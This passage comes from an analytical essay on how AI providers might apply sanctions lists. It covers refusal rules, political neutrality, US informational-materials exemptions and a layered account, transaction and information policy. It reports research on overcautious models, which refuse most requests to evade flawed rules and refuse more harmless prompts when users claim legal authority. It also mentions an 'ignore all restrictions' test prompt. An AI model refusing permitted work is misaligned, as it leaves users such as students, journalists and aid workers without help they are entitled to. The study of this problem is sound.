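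The Irish subsidiary is in the worst position, and such arrangements aren't unusual, since ChatGPT's European users contract with OpenAI Ireland. All five refusal rules create legal problems for it. The any-list rule breaks EU law, as does the home-state rule if the home state is taken to be the United States. Under the other three, the model serves Visser, which exposes the American parent that runs it to liability under US law. Adding the American list to those three rules fixed their breaches of US law in the earlier cases, but here it would make them break EU law.

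The subsidiary would need permission from one of the two governments. It could ask the Commission to let it comply with the American sanctions, and under *Bank Melli* applying would itself help its case in any litigation. Its parent could ask OFAC for a specific licence to keep serving the court. If both refused, the group could transfer the court's contract and Visser's half-finished filing to a European provider before April.

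## Whether any of the rules is politically neutral

If an American provider drops the International Criminal Court as a customer in April 2027, European critics will probably accuse it of siding with Washington. The provider can answer that it took no side and only applied its refusal rule. How good that answer is depends on what "neutral" means. The word has at least three meanings here:

- The model makes no political judgement of its own.
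- The rule treats all governments alike.
- The refusals fall evenly across political sides.

### Testing the rules against each meaning

Every rule is fairly neutral under the first meaning. The model checks a name against one or more lists and then refuses or helps, whatever its training data contained about the party. It still has to judge whether the Viktor Karsholm in a request is the listed one and, if the provider uses the British or EU ownership tests, who controls his companies. These are questions of fact, but a politically biased model could give biased answers. Since this applies to all the rules, a provider has little reason to prefer one of them under the first meaning.

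A provider can test the second meaning by imagining that two governments swap lists. If Britain and China did so, a model under an any-list rule that counts the UN, US, EU and UK lists would start refusing Northrop Grumman and stop refusing parties that only Britain had listed, so the rule doesn't treat the two governments alike. If Britain and the United States swapped lists instead, $c(p)$ would stay the same for every party and no answer would change. Like the any-list rule, the agreement rule and the quorums are even-handed between the governments whose lists count and ignore all other governments' lists.

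Counting every government's list would remove the political choice of whose lists to include. But the any-list rule would then apply Iran's listings to users in Madrid, and the agreement rule would refuse almost nobody.

The user-jurisdiction rule comes closest to passing, because each government's list applies only on its own territory. After the swap, users in Leeds would get the answers that users in Shanghai get now, and vice versa. But the rule requires providers to defer as much to a government that lists its critics as to one that lists arms smugglers. The home-state rule fails for any single provider, because that provider follows one government and ignores the rest. If every provider adopted it, each government would have equal power over its own companies, but most governments have no leading AI company to influence.

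None of the rules is neutral in the third sense. The American list includes many Russian targets, China's asset freezes mostly target American arms makers, and the UN list omits anyone a permanent member protects.

A rule that refuses more firms from one bloc than from another isn't necessarily biased. Suppose two rival blocs have 1,000 shipping firms each, and 40 firms in the first bloc smuggle weapons but only 10 in the second do. A perfect rule would refuse those 50 firms and no others. To make the totals equal, the provider would have to serve 30 smugglers or refuse 30 honest firms. Equal totals would therefore be a bad target, though a large difference is a reason to look more closely at a list.

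| Rule | Model makes no judgement of its own | Governments treated alike | Refusals fall evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-list | Mostly | Only those whose lists count | No |
| Agreement | Mostly | Only those whose lists count | No, though there are few refusals |
| User-jurisdiction | Mostly | Yes, each on its own territory | No, and the tilt differs by country |
| Home-state | Mostly | No | No, they follow one government's policy |

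### Sanctions without the UN

Governments also disagree about whether a country should impose sanctions without a Security Council decision. Opponents call such sanctions "unilateral coercive measures". On 1 October 2026 China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, condemned them on behalf of 28 countries, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026). The group included Russia, Iran, Egypt, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cuba. Some of its members are under sanctions, and China, Russia and Iran also impose unilateral sanctions themselves.

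Xinhua's *中方在联大三委作共同发言 敦促遏止单边强制措施* (2026) sets out the legal part of the case more fully. The 28 countries say that unilateral measures violate the sovereign equality of states, interfere in their internal affairs and breach the UN Charter. On this view, no state has the authority to punish another for its policies. They also blame the measures, together with secondary sanctions and overcompliance, for harm to health, education and food security in developing countries. This humanitarian argument seems stronger than the legal one because patients who can't get a drug when a foreign bank is overcautious don't deserve the harm, whichever state started the dispute.

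Research on sanctions gives the critics some support. Djankov cites studies finding that unilateral sanctions often miss their targets and that multilateral ones tend to be better targeted.

The best defence of unilateral sanctions also starts from sovereignty. A government that freezes assets in its own banks is deciding what happens on its own territory, and no country is obliged to trade with every other. If only UN sanctions were legitimate, Russia's veto would have ruled out any sanctions over Ukraine.

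This defence covers a British freeze in London, but it doesn't obviously cover an AI model that refuses a buyer in Jakarta because of a British listing, since Britain has no claim to decide what happens there. The EU makes a similar distinction: it imposes many sanctions of its own, but in an October 2026 debate on Cuba it objected to the extraterritorial effect of American ones, according to UA.News' *UN General Assembly calls on US to lift embargo against Cuba* (2026). A provider that accepted both the sovereignty argument and the defence would apply each list only in the jurisdiction that issued it, which is roughly the user-jurisdiction rule.

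### How governments vote

The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, regularly sides with the critics. Its resolutions on the subject aren't binding.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and unilateral coercive measures, committee, 2024 | 127 | 55 | 0 |
| International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures, June 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| Unilateral economic measures against developing countries, committee, 24 November 2025 | 123 | 15 | 39 |
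| US embargo on Cuba, 28 October 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

The first count comes from a United Nations meeting report. The UN General Assembly's *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures* records that the Assembly adopted another resolution under the same title at its next session. The second count comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*, which lists the United Arab Emirates among the abstainers. The third, from a United Nations list of committee decisions, is the most recent of the four on unilateral measures in general. The subject was still contentious in mid-November 2026, when people on X claimed that a UN resolution on unilateral sanctions supported dictatorships. Soto Lara (2026) rejected the claim in *Falso que la resolución de la ONU sobre sanciones unilaterales apoya dictaduras*, written for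 the Mexican fact-checking site Verificado.

In a 2024 committee vote, 55 countries opposed the human rights text. In the committee vote on the economic text a year later, only 15 countries voted against and 39 abstained, 54 in total. If these are mostly the same countries, around 40 governments reject the claim that unilateral sanctions violate human rights but won't vote to defend economic coercion of developing countries.

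The Cuban vote shows how much these counts depend on the target and on diplomatic pressure. Hindustan Times' *UN condemns US sanctions on Cuba as 17 countries vote against resolution* reports that the same resolution passed in 2025 by 165 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. It lost 35 supporters in a year after the Trump administration lobbied against it. AP's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* reports that Germany and Italy abstained for the first time. Chile and Peru said they abstained because of Cuba's human rights record, which is an objection to the Cuban government and has little bearing on whether embargoes are lawful. Slovenia, which had asked the EU in 2025 to shield the International Criminal Court from American sanctions, voted with the United States on Cuba.

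The United States says it wants to make Cuba's communist government change its policies. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, denied that there is a blockade and pointed to $876 million of American exports to the island in the first eight months of 2026. Cuba's foreign minister called the measures collective punishment. Both claims are about Cuba alone, so neither settles whether unilateral sanctions are legitimate in general.

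A provider can't stay out of this dispute. If its model refuses the buyer in Jakarta because of an American listing, it extends a kind of measure that most governments vote against. If the model ignores every national list, the provider adopts the position of the 28 countries. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue more generally that taking no position still favours whichever side is stronger.

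### Moving the judgement to the choice of list

When a model refuses a request involving Karsholm Freight because the company is on the SDN List, it relies on OFAC's judgement of the company. But the provider decided that OFAC's opinion should count in Jakarta and that the opinion of China's commerce or foreign ministry should not. The provider therefore still makes a political judgement, but makes it when choosing the list instead of when handling each request.

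Adopting a list still matters because the provider makes one decision in advance about nearly 20,000 names instead of deciding on each name as it comes up. An executive who picks a list without studying the entries can't easily use it to retaliate against a particular company.

The difference shrinks as the provider learns what is on the list. An American provider that adopted the home-state rule in 2024 did not choose to refuse the International Criminal Court, which the United States had not yet listed. If it keeps the rule after October 2026, it does so knowing that the court is included. It has little choice where American law requires the refusal, but otherwise keeping the rule is a decision about the court.

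A list also reflects the interests of the government that wrote it. The ten rich Russians Djankov discusses, whom only the United States or only the EU had sanctioned, may be an example. Of the eight missing from the EU list, one ran a company that supplied more than a quarter of Europe's nickel imports. Two co-owned both the arms maker Kalashnikov Group and a train builder with businesses across Europe. Another controlled Europe's largest producer of phosphate fertiliser. Of the two missing from the American list, one owned most of a fertiliser company with 16 per cent of the American market, and the other had invested in about two dozen American firms.

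Djankov plausibly suspects that such business ties protected them, and he cites reports that Belgium blocked EU sanctions on diamonds, Greece on oil tankers and Hungary on gas. But ten people is a very small sample, and he describes the evidence on the American side as weaker. He also looked for business ties among people who had escaped a list, without checking how many of those on it had similar ties. A Russian billionaire with no business in Europe would be unusual, so the ties might not explain why these people escaped, as the VoxEU analysis also suggests.

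If governments do protect their suppliers, the choice of rule determines how far the protection reaches:

- Under the agreement rule, it reaches everyone. If the EU spares a nickel producer, the model helps his customers in Houston too, apart from anything the provider's own law forbids.
- Under the any-list rule, the protection fails as soon as another government lists him. But if a government lists a foreign company to help a domestic competitor, that favour takes effect worldwide.
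- Under the user-jurisdiction and home-state rules, the model copies one government's favours, either those of the user's government or those of the provider's.

Sanctions from a multilateral body such as the UN might limit this bias, as Djankov suggests, but Russia's veto would have kept all of these people off the UN's list.

### What models refuse without a published rule

A provider could avoid lists and let the model judge each request. Some evidence shows how models behave when users haven't been told the rule. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 models and model settings from companies in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. It covered 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures with Wikipedia articles in all six official UN languages.

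The researchers asked each model "Tell me about" each person, in every UN language that the model supported. They kept 156,486 answers. Another AI model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. About 3.3 per cent, or some 5,200, were refusals.

Some models refused more often when asked about people from their developer's country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, and most often when asked in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of the remaining models showed no such pattern. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

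A model can also answer but leave something out. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model did not mention something, such as a crime linked to the person, that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. In English, GPT-4o omitted at least one such crime for 9 per cent of the 310 people in the "other developed countries" group. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out. That finding is fragile, because the models reached 80 per cent agreement for only nine people born in China, so one omission changes the rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models were also Western, so a non-Western model could appear to omit something merely because it disagreed with them.

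The refusal counts also have problems. Some models replied that they had no information about the person, which may have been true. When Gemini replied that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, the evaluator marked that as a refusal. On sanctions questions, a model should point out when two people share a name. The models date from around 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates don't describe today's products.

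Even so, the study suggests that a model's unexplained refusals can reflect its maker's politics. A home-state sanctions rule would make a Russian model refuse dealings with Russia's foreign opponents, whereas the Russian models in the study most often refused to discuss Russians. A sanctions rule for payments would not remove those refusals.

Fisher and colleagues put 30 harmful political questions to several models and found large differences between them. GPT-4o refused every question, but Llama 3.3 failed to refuse 30 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 failed to refuse 83 per cent. If providers leave the decision to the model, the result depends heavily on which model the user has.

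### Why a published rule is easier to contest

A published list-based rule hides the political judgement much less than a model does. This is the best reply to the charge that such a rule only hides that judgement, and the differences between models support it. Suppose the model tells the manager in Lyon that it won't draft her contract because Karsholm Freight is on the SDN List and the provider applies that list everywhere. She can check whether the company is on the list, whether the model has confused it with another company, and whether a general licence covers the deal. If the refusal follows the rule, she can still argue that the provider shouldn't apply American sanctions in France.

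She could do none of this with an answer like DeepSeek's about the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. DeepSeek said it could not answer because it was designed to be helpful and harmless. Refusals that come from a model's training can also vary at random, so the model might answer the same question on the second attempt. Noels and colleagues needed more than 150,000 answers to detect patterns that a provider with a fixed rule could describe in a sentence.

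The reply shows that a rule can be open, which is different from being neutral. A buyer in Jakarta who reads that the model follows American law understands why it refused him but cannot change the law. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about fixed decision procedures, which are transparent and repeatable but also rigid, and reflect their designers' biases. A published rule could also serve as evidence against the provider under a blocking law.

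### A way to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that an AI system can't be perfectly neutral, partly because the moderate position between left and right is itself political. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to get closer to it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and one to all the AI systems in use.

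Uniform neutrality is the most useful form of neutrality for testing refusal rules. It requires $M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$, where $M$ is the model's answer, $x$ is a request, and $K$ and $L$ are two sets of facts about the user. For example, $x$ could be a request for the Karsholm contract, with $K$ placing the user in Houston and $L$ in Lyon. The any-list and agreement rules pass, as does the home-state rule for a given provider. The user-jurisdiction rule fails because the model refuses the user in Houston and helps the one in Lyon.

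The rule that came closest to treating all governments alike thus fails a test of treating all users alike. When two governments' lists differ, no rule can both treat users alike and apply each government's law in its own territory. If the law in Houston forbids a deal that the law in Lyon allows, the first requires the same answer in both cities and the second requires different answers.

Fisher and colleagues also describe "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors each user's views. The user-jurisdiction rule looks similar, but it mirrors the position of the user's government, which for a dissident in Dubai would be nearly the opposite of their own views.

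Their test for the whole market, "neutrality through diversity", requires the available systems to give sufficiently varied answers to the same request. If an American model refuses the buyer in Lyon (scored as 1) while a French and a Chinese model help her (each scored as 0), the variance of the three answers is 2/9. If all three providers adopt the same any-list rule, the variance is zero. The results below assume that every provider uses the same lists and that no provider's own law overrides its rule.

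| Rule | Same answer for every user of one model | Answers to one user differ between providers |
|---|---|---|
| Any-list | Yes | No |
| Agreement | Yes | No |
| User-jurisdiction | No | No |
| Home-state | Yes | Yes |

Only the home-state rule passes both tests, although it did worst at treating governments alike. Its result in the last column matters only if users know which government each model follows and can switch models. Fisher and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose their systems' political biases, and that most models leaned the same way at the time of their study.

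Their paper also warns that refusing requests from only one political side makes the whole system biased. Suppose a machine shop in Ohio wants help with a bid to Northrop Grumman, and one in Russia wants help with a bid to an arms factory that the US, the EU and the UK have listed. Under an any-list rule based on Western lists, or an American provider's home-state rule, the model helps the first shop and refuses the second. It helps both under the user-jurisdiction rule, and also under the agreement rule if the UN list is one of those that must agree. Someone who blames Russia for the war will see the equal treatment as indifference to who attacked whom, and the test does not answer that objection.

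Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels, to make biases visible. A label for refusals could state which lists the provider applies, which ownership test it uses, whether it honours general licences, and how many of the refused parties come from each country. They leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what a label contains. This is a serious difficulty for labels about political opinions, which are hard to measure, but less so for sanctions, because most of the lists are public and anyone who doubts a provider's figures could repeat the count.

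## Whether accounts, transactions and information need the same rule

A provider has to choose among the four rules only if one rule must cover accounts, transactions and questions alike. It could instead check its subscribers against its home state's list, add the user's local list whenever the model makes a payment, and use no list when a student in Nairobi asks how many ships Karsholm Freight runs. A label that names one set of lists and one ownership test suits a provider that applies the same rule to everything its model does.

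### The case for one rule

A single rule is easier to build and to explain. The provider needs one check, and users can predict the result. If Karsholm Freight is off limits, the model won't help with anything that involves the company. With several rules, the provider's software has to classify each request before it can apply the right one, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

One rule also seems to leave fewer gaps. If the model refuses to pay Karsholm Freight but answers questions about it, a user could ask for the usual payment terms and a covering letter, then complete the deal without the model. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that illicit actors already use generative AI to forge documents and invent networks of companies, so text alone can help someone evade sanctions.

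The forgery example supports a single rule less than it seems to. A forger who wants an invoice from an invented trading company has no reason to mention the listed party behind it, so a rule triggered by listed names would not apply to his request. A model should refuse to forge invoices whether or not a listed party is involved.

A single rule for accounts, transactions and information is hardest on people who only want to ask about a listed party, such as students, journalists and compliance officers.

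### What American law exempts

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which doesn't let the president regulate most communication that transfers nothing of value. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) explains that Congress added the Berman Amendment in 1988 to protect trade in "informational materials", and extended it to newer media in 1994. The current text, quoted in *Notable Applications of the Definition of "Information or Informational Materials"*, applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and gives publications, films and news wire feeds as examples. So an American publisher could probably sell Viktor Karsholm a maritime law book that is already in print.

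The publisher could not write one for him, because the exemption in OFAC's Iran regulations doesn't cover information "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, according to the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules). It also excludes substantive alterations to existing works, marketing and business consulting, and software under certain export controls.

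The Third Circuit applied this limit to software in *U.S. v. Amirnazmi* (2011). A chemical engineer had marketed a program called ChemPlan to Iranian buyers. It projected demand from variables that the user chose. *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011) reports that the judges held this "dynamic" tool was not exempt. They accepted the "fully created" test as a permissible reading of the statute and rejected the argument that it was too vague.

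OFAC took a similarly narrow view of academic talks. According to *Case No. IA-2016-325474-1*, a commentary on one of the agency's letters, academics needed a licence to present civil engineering papers at conferences in Iran, even though they based the papers on published literature.

### Where an AI answer fits

A model's answer doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and it depends on what the user types, much as ChemPlan's projections did. The model learned from existing works, but the engineers' papers also drew on existing works. These precedents suggest that an answer written for Karsholm would not be exempt. But none of them involved a language model, and the argument is weaker if the model only recites a published statute.

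The status of code and technical data is less clear. *Case No. CU-2012-295565-1* describes an OFAC letter under the Cuba rules that treated an antibody's amino-acid sequence as exempt information. The Justice Department uses a narrower definition in its rule on sales of Americans' sensitive data. The eCFR's *Information or informational materials* shows that this definition covers only "expressive" material and excludes anything technical or functional, as well as datasets built to a customer's specifications. A script that a model writes on request would fall outside the Justice Department's definition because it is both functional and made to order. Under OFAC's approach, the script's technical content might be acceptable, but the fact that it was made to order could still be a problem.

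This uncertainty doesn't affect the student in Nairobi. A provider needs an exemption only for what sanctions would otherwise forbid, and Karsholm Freight receives nothing when she reads about its ships. The provider would need an exemption if Karsholm himself asked for the birthday poem. The status of AI output therefore matters mainly for deciding who may have an account.

Talking to a listed person can also be lawful. OFAC states in *FAQ 1190* that Americans don't violate its sanctions by engaging in constitutionally protected speech. In 2024, after a lawsuit, OFAC told the Foundation for Global Political Exchange that the foundation could include sanctioned people in political discussions, according to the Knight Institute, whose lawyers worked on the case. Hogan Lovells' *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation in public* quotes the agency's conclusion that hosting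 them as speakers in the circumstances described was "not a service prohibited by U.S. sanctions". Morgan Lewis notes that this conclusion depended partly on the foundation not paying the speakers or giving them food or lodging.

### Licences for communication and aid

Some general licences permit certain kinds of service even where sanctions cover a whole country. OFAC first licensed internet communication with people in Iran in 2010 to support the free flow of information to them, according to its *Interpretive Guidance and Statement of Licensing Policy on Internet Freedom in Iran*. The Iran licence leaves the same doubt about AI assistants as General Licence 14 for the International Criminal Court does.

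The UN separates humanitarian aid from other dealings with listed parties. On 9 December 2022 the Security Council adopted resolution 2664, which permits the funds, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs, even if UN asset freezes would otherwise forbid them. Konstandakis reproduces the text in *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*. It has several limits:

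- It covers UN bodies, international organisations, certain humanitarian groups and charities that take part in UN aid plans, along with their employees and partners when they act in those roles.
- It applies to UN asset freezes, and leaves travel bans, arms embargoes and national sanctions in place.
- Aid providers should make "reasonable efforts" to limit any benefit to listed parties.

The last condition allows for the risk that some benefit reaches a listed party. The *Interpretive Note on Resolution 2664* (2023), from the Harvard law programme HLS PILAC, interprets the resolution as rejecting a "zero-tolerance" approach to that risk. A model that refuses every payment to a listed port operator is therefore stricter than the Security Council.

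The Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 with 14 votes in favour and India abstaining. India's ambassador warned that terrorist groups in her region had posed as charities to raise money, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022). This is a good reason to verify who is asking. The Emirati delegate had the opposite worry, that the resolution might leave out some genuine aid groups. China's delegate said that the greatest risk to aid agencies came from national sanctions, which the resolution doesn't cover.

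The exemption was to apply to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list for only two years, but the United Nations reported that the Council voted unanimously in 2024 to keep it in force. The United States issued matching general licences on 20 December 2022. They cover official US government business, the work of certain international organisations, humanitarian work by charities, and supplies such as food and medicine.

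### A policy in three layers

A provider could build these distinctions into one policy as follows:

1. **Accounts.** When someone signs up, the provider checks them against $F(h)$, its home state's list. If they are on it and no licence applies, they get no account.
2. **Actions.** Before the model moves money, goods or services to or from a party $p$, the provider's software refuses if $p$ is in $F(h)$ or in $F(u)$, the user's local list, unless a licence covers the deal. It first confirms the party's identity with something like a registration number, because names alone often match the wrong person.
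3. **Information.** When the user asks about a listed party, the model answers without checking any list. Its other safety rules still apply, so it won't explain how to hide a payment.

The rule for accounts is slightly too simple, because an American provider should also check its customers in Munich against the EU list. For transactions, a licence from one government doesn't lift another government's freeze, so a deal with a party on both governments' lists needs permission under both laws.

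Incoming money is an exception, since an American provider's payment tool would have to block funds from Karsholm Freight instead of refusing them.

### Four users

Suppose four users each give an American provider's model a task. Karsholm Freight is on the US list only, and the port company in the second row is on both the US and UN lists.

| User | Task | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist in Manila | Find out who owns Karsholm Freight and prepare questions for him | Information | The model helps |
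| Aid worker with an OFAC licence | Pay a port company so that food can be unloaded | Action | The model pays, if local law also permits it |
| Compliance officer in São Paulo | Assess whether a deal with Karsholm Freight would breach US sanctions | Information | The model helps |
| Purchasing manager in Lyon | Pay Karsholm Freight's invoice | Action | The model refuses |

The journalist's request would be different if she wanted to pay Karsholm for the interview, because paying him is an action. She would also have a problem if he sent her an article and she asked the model to rewrite it for him. The exemption for informational materials doesn't cover substantive alterations, so the provider would have to find a licence that did.

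For the aid worker, the provider has to know that the licence exists and covers the payment. When a customer uses one of the humanitarian general licences, OFAC tells banks that they may "reasonably rely" on information they have in the ordinary course of business, unless they have reason to know that the payment falls outside the licence. An AI provider that isn't a financial institution could only argue that the same standard should apply to it. Local law still matters, because each UN member has to write resolution 2664 into its own law.

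The compliance officer has the clearest legal support. OFAC lets Americans research whether a deal is legal and advise a foreign company on that question, even if an American would be forbidden to make the deal. Americans may not offer this service to anyone on the SDN List, so Karsholm Freight's own compliance officer could not receive it. They also may not "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a deal that they would be forbidden to make themselves. If the model can click "approve" in the firm's purchasing system, that click belongs in the action layer.

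The same guidance makes the manager's contract riskier than it would be under French law alone. OFAC's examples of forbidden help include voting for a deal as a board member and signing its documents. Drafting isn't among them, but writing a contract that needs only a signature could plausibly count as facilitating the deal. A cautious American provider would therefore treat drafting the contract as an action and refuse to do it, but would still explain what such contracts usually contain. A French provider could draft the contract for the manager in Lyon but would refuse the buyer in Houston, because the American list applies to her.

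### What models do without clear instructions

The information layer works only if the model answers when no list check applies. Models often refuse to help people get round a rule, even a bad one. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 1,290 requests for help evading rules made by 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the requests.

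Some of the rules were fair and served as controls. Each of the others had one of four flaws: the authority had no right to make it, its content was unjust or absurd, the authority applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule.

They then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families and had GPT-5.4 classify the answers without labels showing which model wrote them. An answer counted as help only if it gave the user concrete steps for getting round the rule. Sympathy, general information and advice to see a lawyer counted as refusals.

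By this measure, the models refused 14,650 of the 19,430 requests that involved flawed rules, or 75.4 per cent. They refused 59.6 per cent even when the answer required no dangerous knowledge. They helped with only 4.2 per cent of the requests to evade fair rules, so they did distinguish between flawed and fair rules, though weakly.

| Model or group | Helped evade flawed rules | Helped evade fair rules |
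|---|---|---|
| All models | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Grok-4, the most helpful | 58.0% | 33.5% |

The least helpful configuration, a small version of GPT-5.4, helped with 7.7 per cent of the requests about flawed rules. Grok-4's figures suggest it was simply more willing to help people break rules of any kind.

GPT-5.4 classified 56.5 per cent of the refusals over flawed rules as cases where the model considered whether the rule deserved obedience and then declined anyway. That share is probably too high, because two human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 tended to report such reasoning where they found none. The reviewers agreed closely with its classification of answers as help or refusal.

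These figures can't be applied directly to sanctions. People usually disagree about whether a listing is unjust, and the researchers deliberately left out disputed cases. Their definition of refusal also includes some good answers. For example, if the manager in Lyon asks an American model to pay Karsholm Freight, it should explain why it can't and suggest that she consult a lawyer.

The study suggests that a vague instruction to "respect sanctions" would be risky. Suppose the woman in Sharjah asks for help with the letter to her listed brother. If a rule forbids contact with him, the model might refuse even if the provider meant to apply only the asset freeze. The provider would have to state that the freeze doesn't cover the letter and test whether the model follows that instruction.

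### Users who claim to hold a licence

Explaining one's job can make a model more likely to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models that a law office could run on its own computers. The 1,000 test prompts looked harmful but were harmless, with 200 in each of five categories such as violence and illegal activity.

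The researchers submitted each prompt in four forms: alone, after a claim to be a defence lawyer, after a claim to work for a national supreme court, and after an instruction to ignore all restrictions. In English, the two claims of authority significantly increased refusals in three of the models. Qwen 3 almost never refused, whatever came before the prompt. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim of authority than after the instruction to ignore restrictions.

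They tested the supreme-court claim in French and German as well. Adding up their counts for the five categories gives these totals:

| Refusals per 1,000 prompts | French, no claim | French, with claim | German, no claim | German, with claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
| Apertus 8B | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

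The software counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed indirect refusals. The models were also tested on 30 real legal documents. With the supreme-court claim, Llama's refusals of the English versions rose from 3 to 16, though the sample is too small to show much.

No prompt mentioned a sanctions licence, and larger models may behave differently. But Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar finding in cybersecurity, where telling a model that the user was authorised also increased refusals. If the same happens with sanctions, the aid worker could be worse off for truthfully mentioning her licence.

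Accepting a user's claim to hold a licence would be no better, since anyone can type that. The provider should therefore verify licences outside the conversation. Its staff could check the charity's licence once and record the permitted parties, purposes and end date in the charity's account. The payment software would then consult that record whatever the aid worker typed. The provider should still test whether the model refuses her before the software checks the record.

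### Advice, code and extra places to fail

Some requests are hard to classify as information or service. A practical test is whether the model's output is made for a particular deal with a named party and is usable with little further work. By this test, a general explanation of shipping contracts is information, and a completed contract with Karsholm Freight is a service. A script that reads any supplier's invoices is general enough to count as information, but one that pays Karsholm Freight every Friday is a service, even though no money moves while the model writes it.

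Advice is harder to classify. Suppose the manager in Lyon asks whether she should accept Karsholm Freight's offer of a 12 per cent discount. The answer goes to her, not the company, which is a reason to treat it as information. But if the model plans the whole negotiation, OFAC might see an American provider as facilitating the deal. No wording of the test will settle every such case, so a provider would have to choose a default for the unclear ones.

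A user can also ask for a contract with the name left blank and type in "Karsholm Freight" afterwards. The layered policy doesn't prevent this, but neither does any single rule that depends on names.

Sorting requests creates errors of its own. Suppose 1,000 requests to an American provider mention Karsholm Freight, of which 900 are questions and 100 are orders to pay it, and no licence applies. A single home-state rule refuses all 1,000. If the layered policy sorts 2 per cent of each kind wrongly, it refuses 18 questions and makes 2 forbidden payments. The single rule avoids those 2 payments but refuses 882 more questions, so it is better only if a forbidden payment is more than 441 times as bad as a refused question.

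A provider worried about a $377,700 penalty might well think it is. It can avoid the choice by making the payment tool check the list before every payment, however the model has sorted the request. The example then has no forbidden payments, if the list is current and the tool identifies the company correctly. Contracts and scripts don't pass through a payment tool, so the provider still has to rely on the model's sorting for those.
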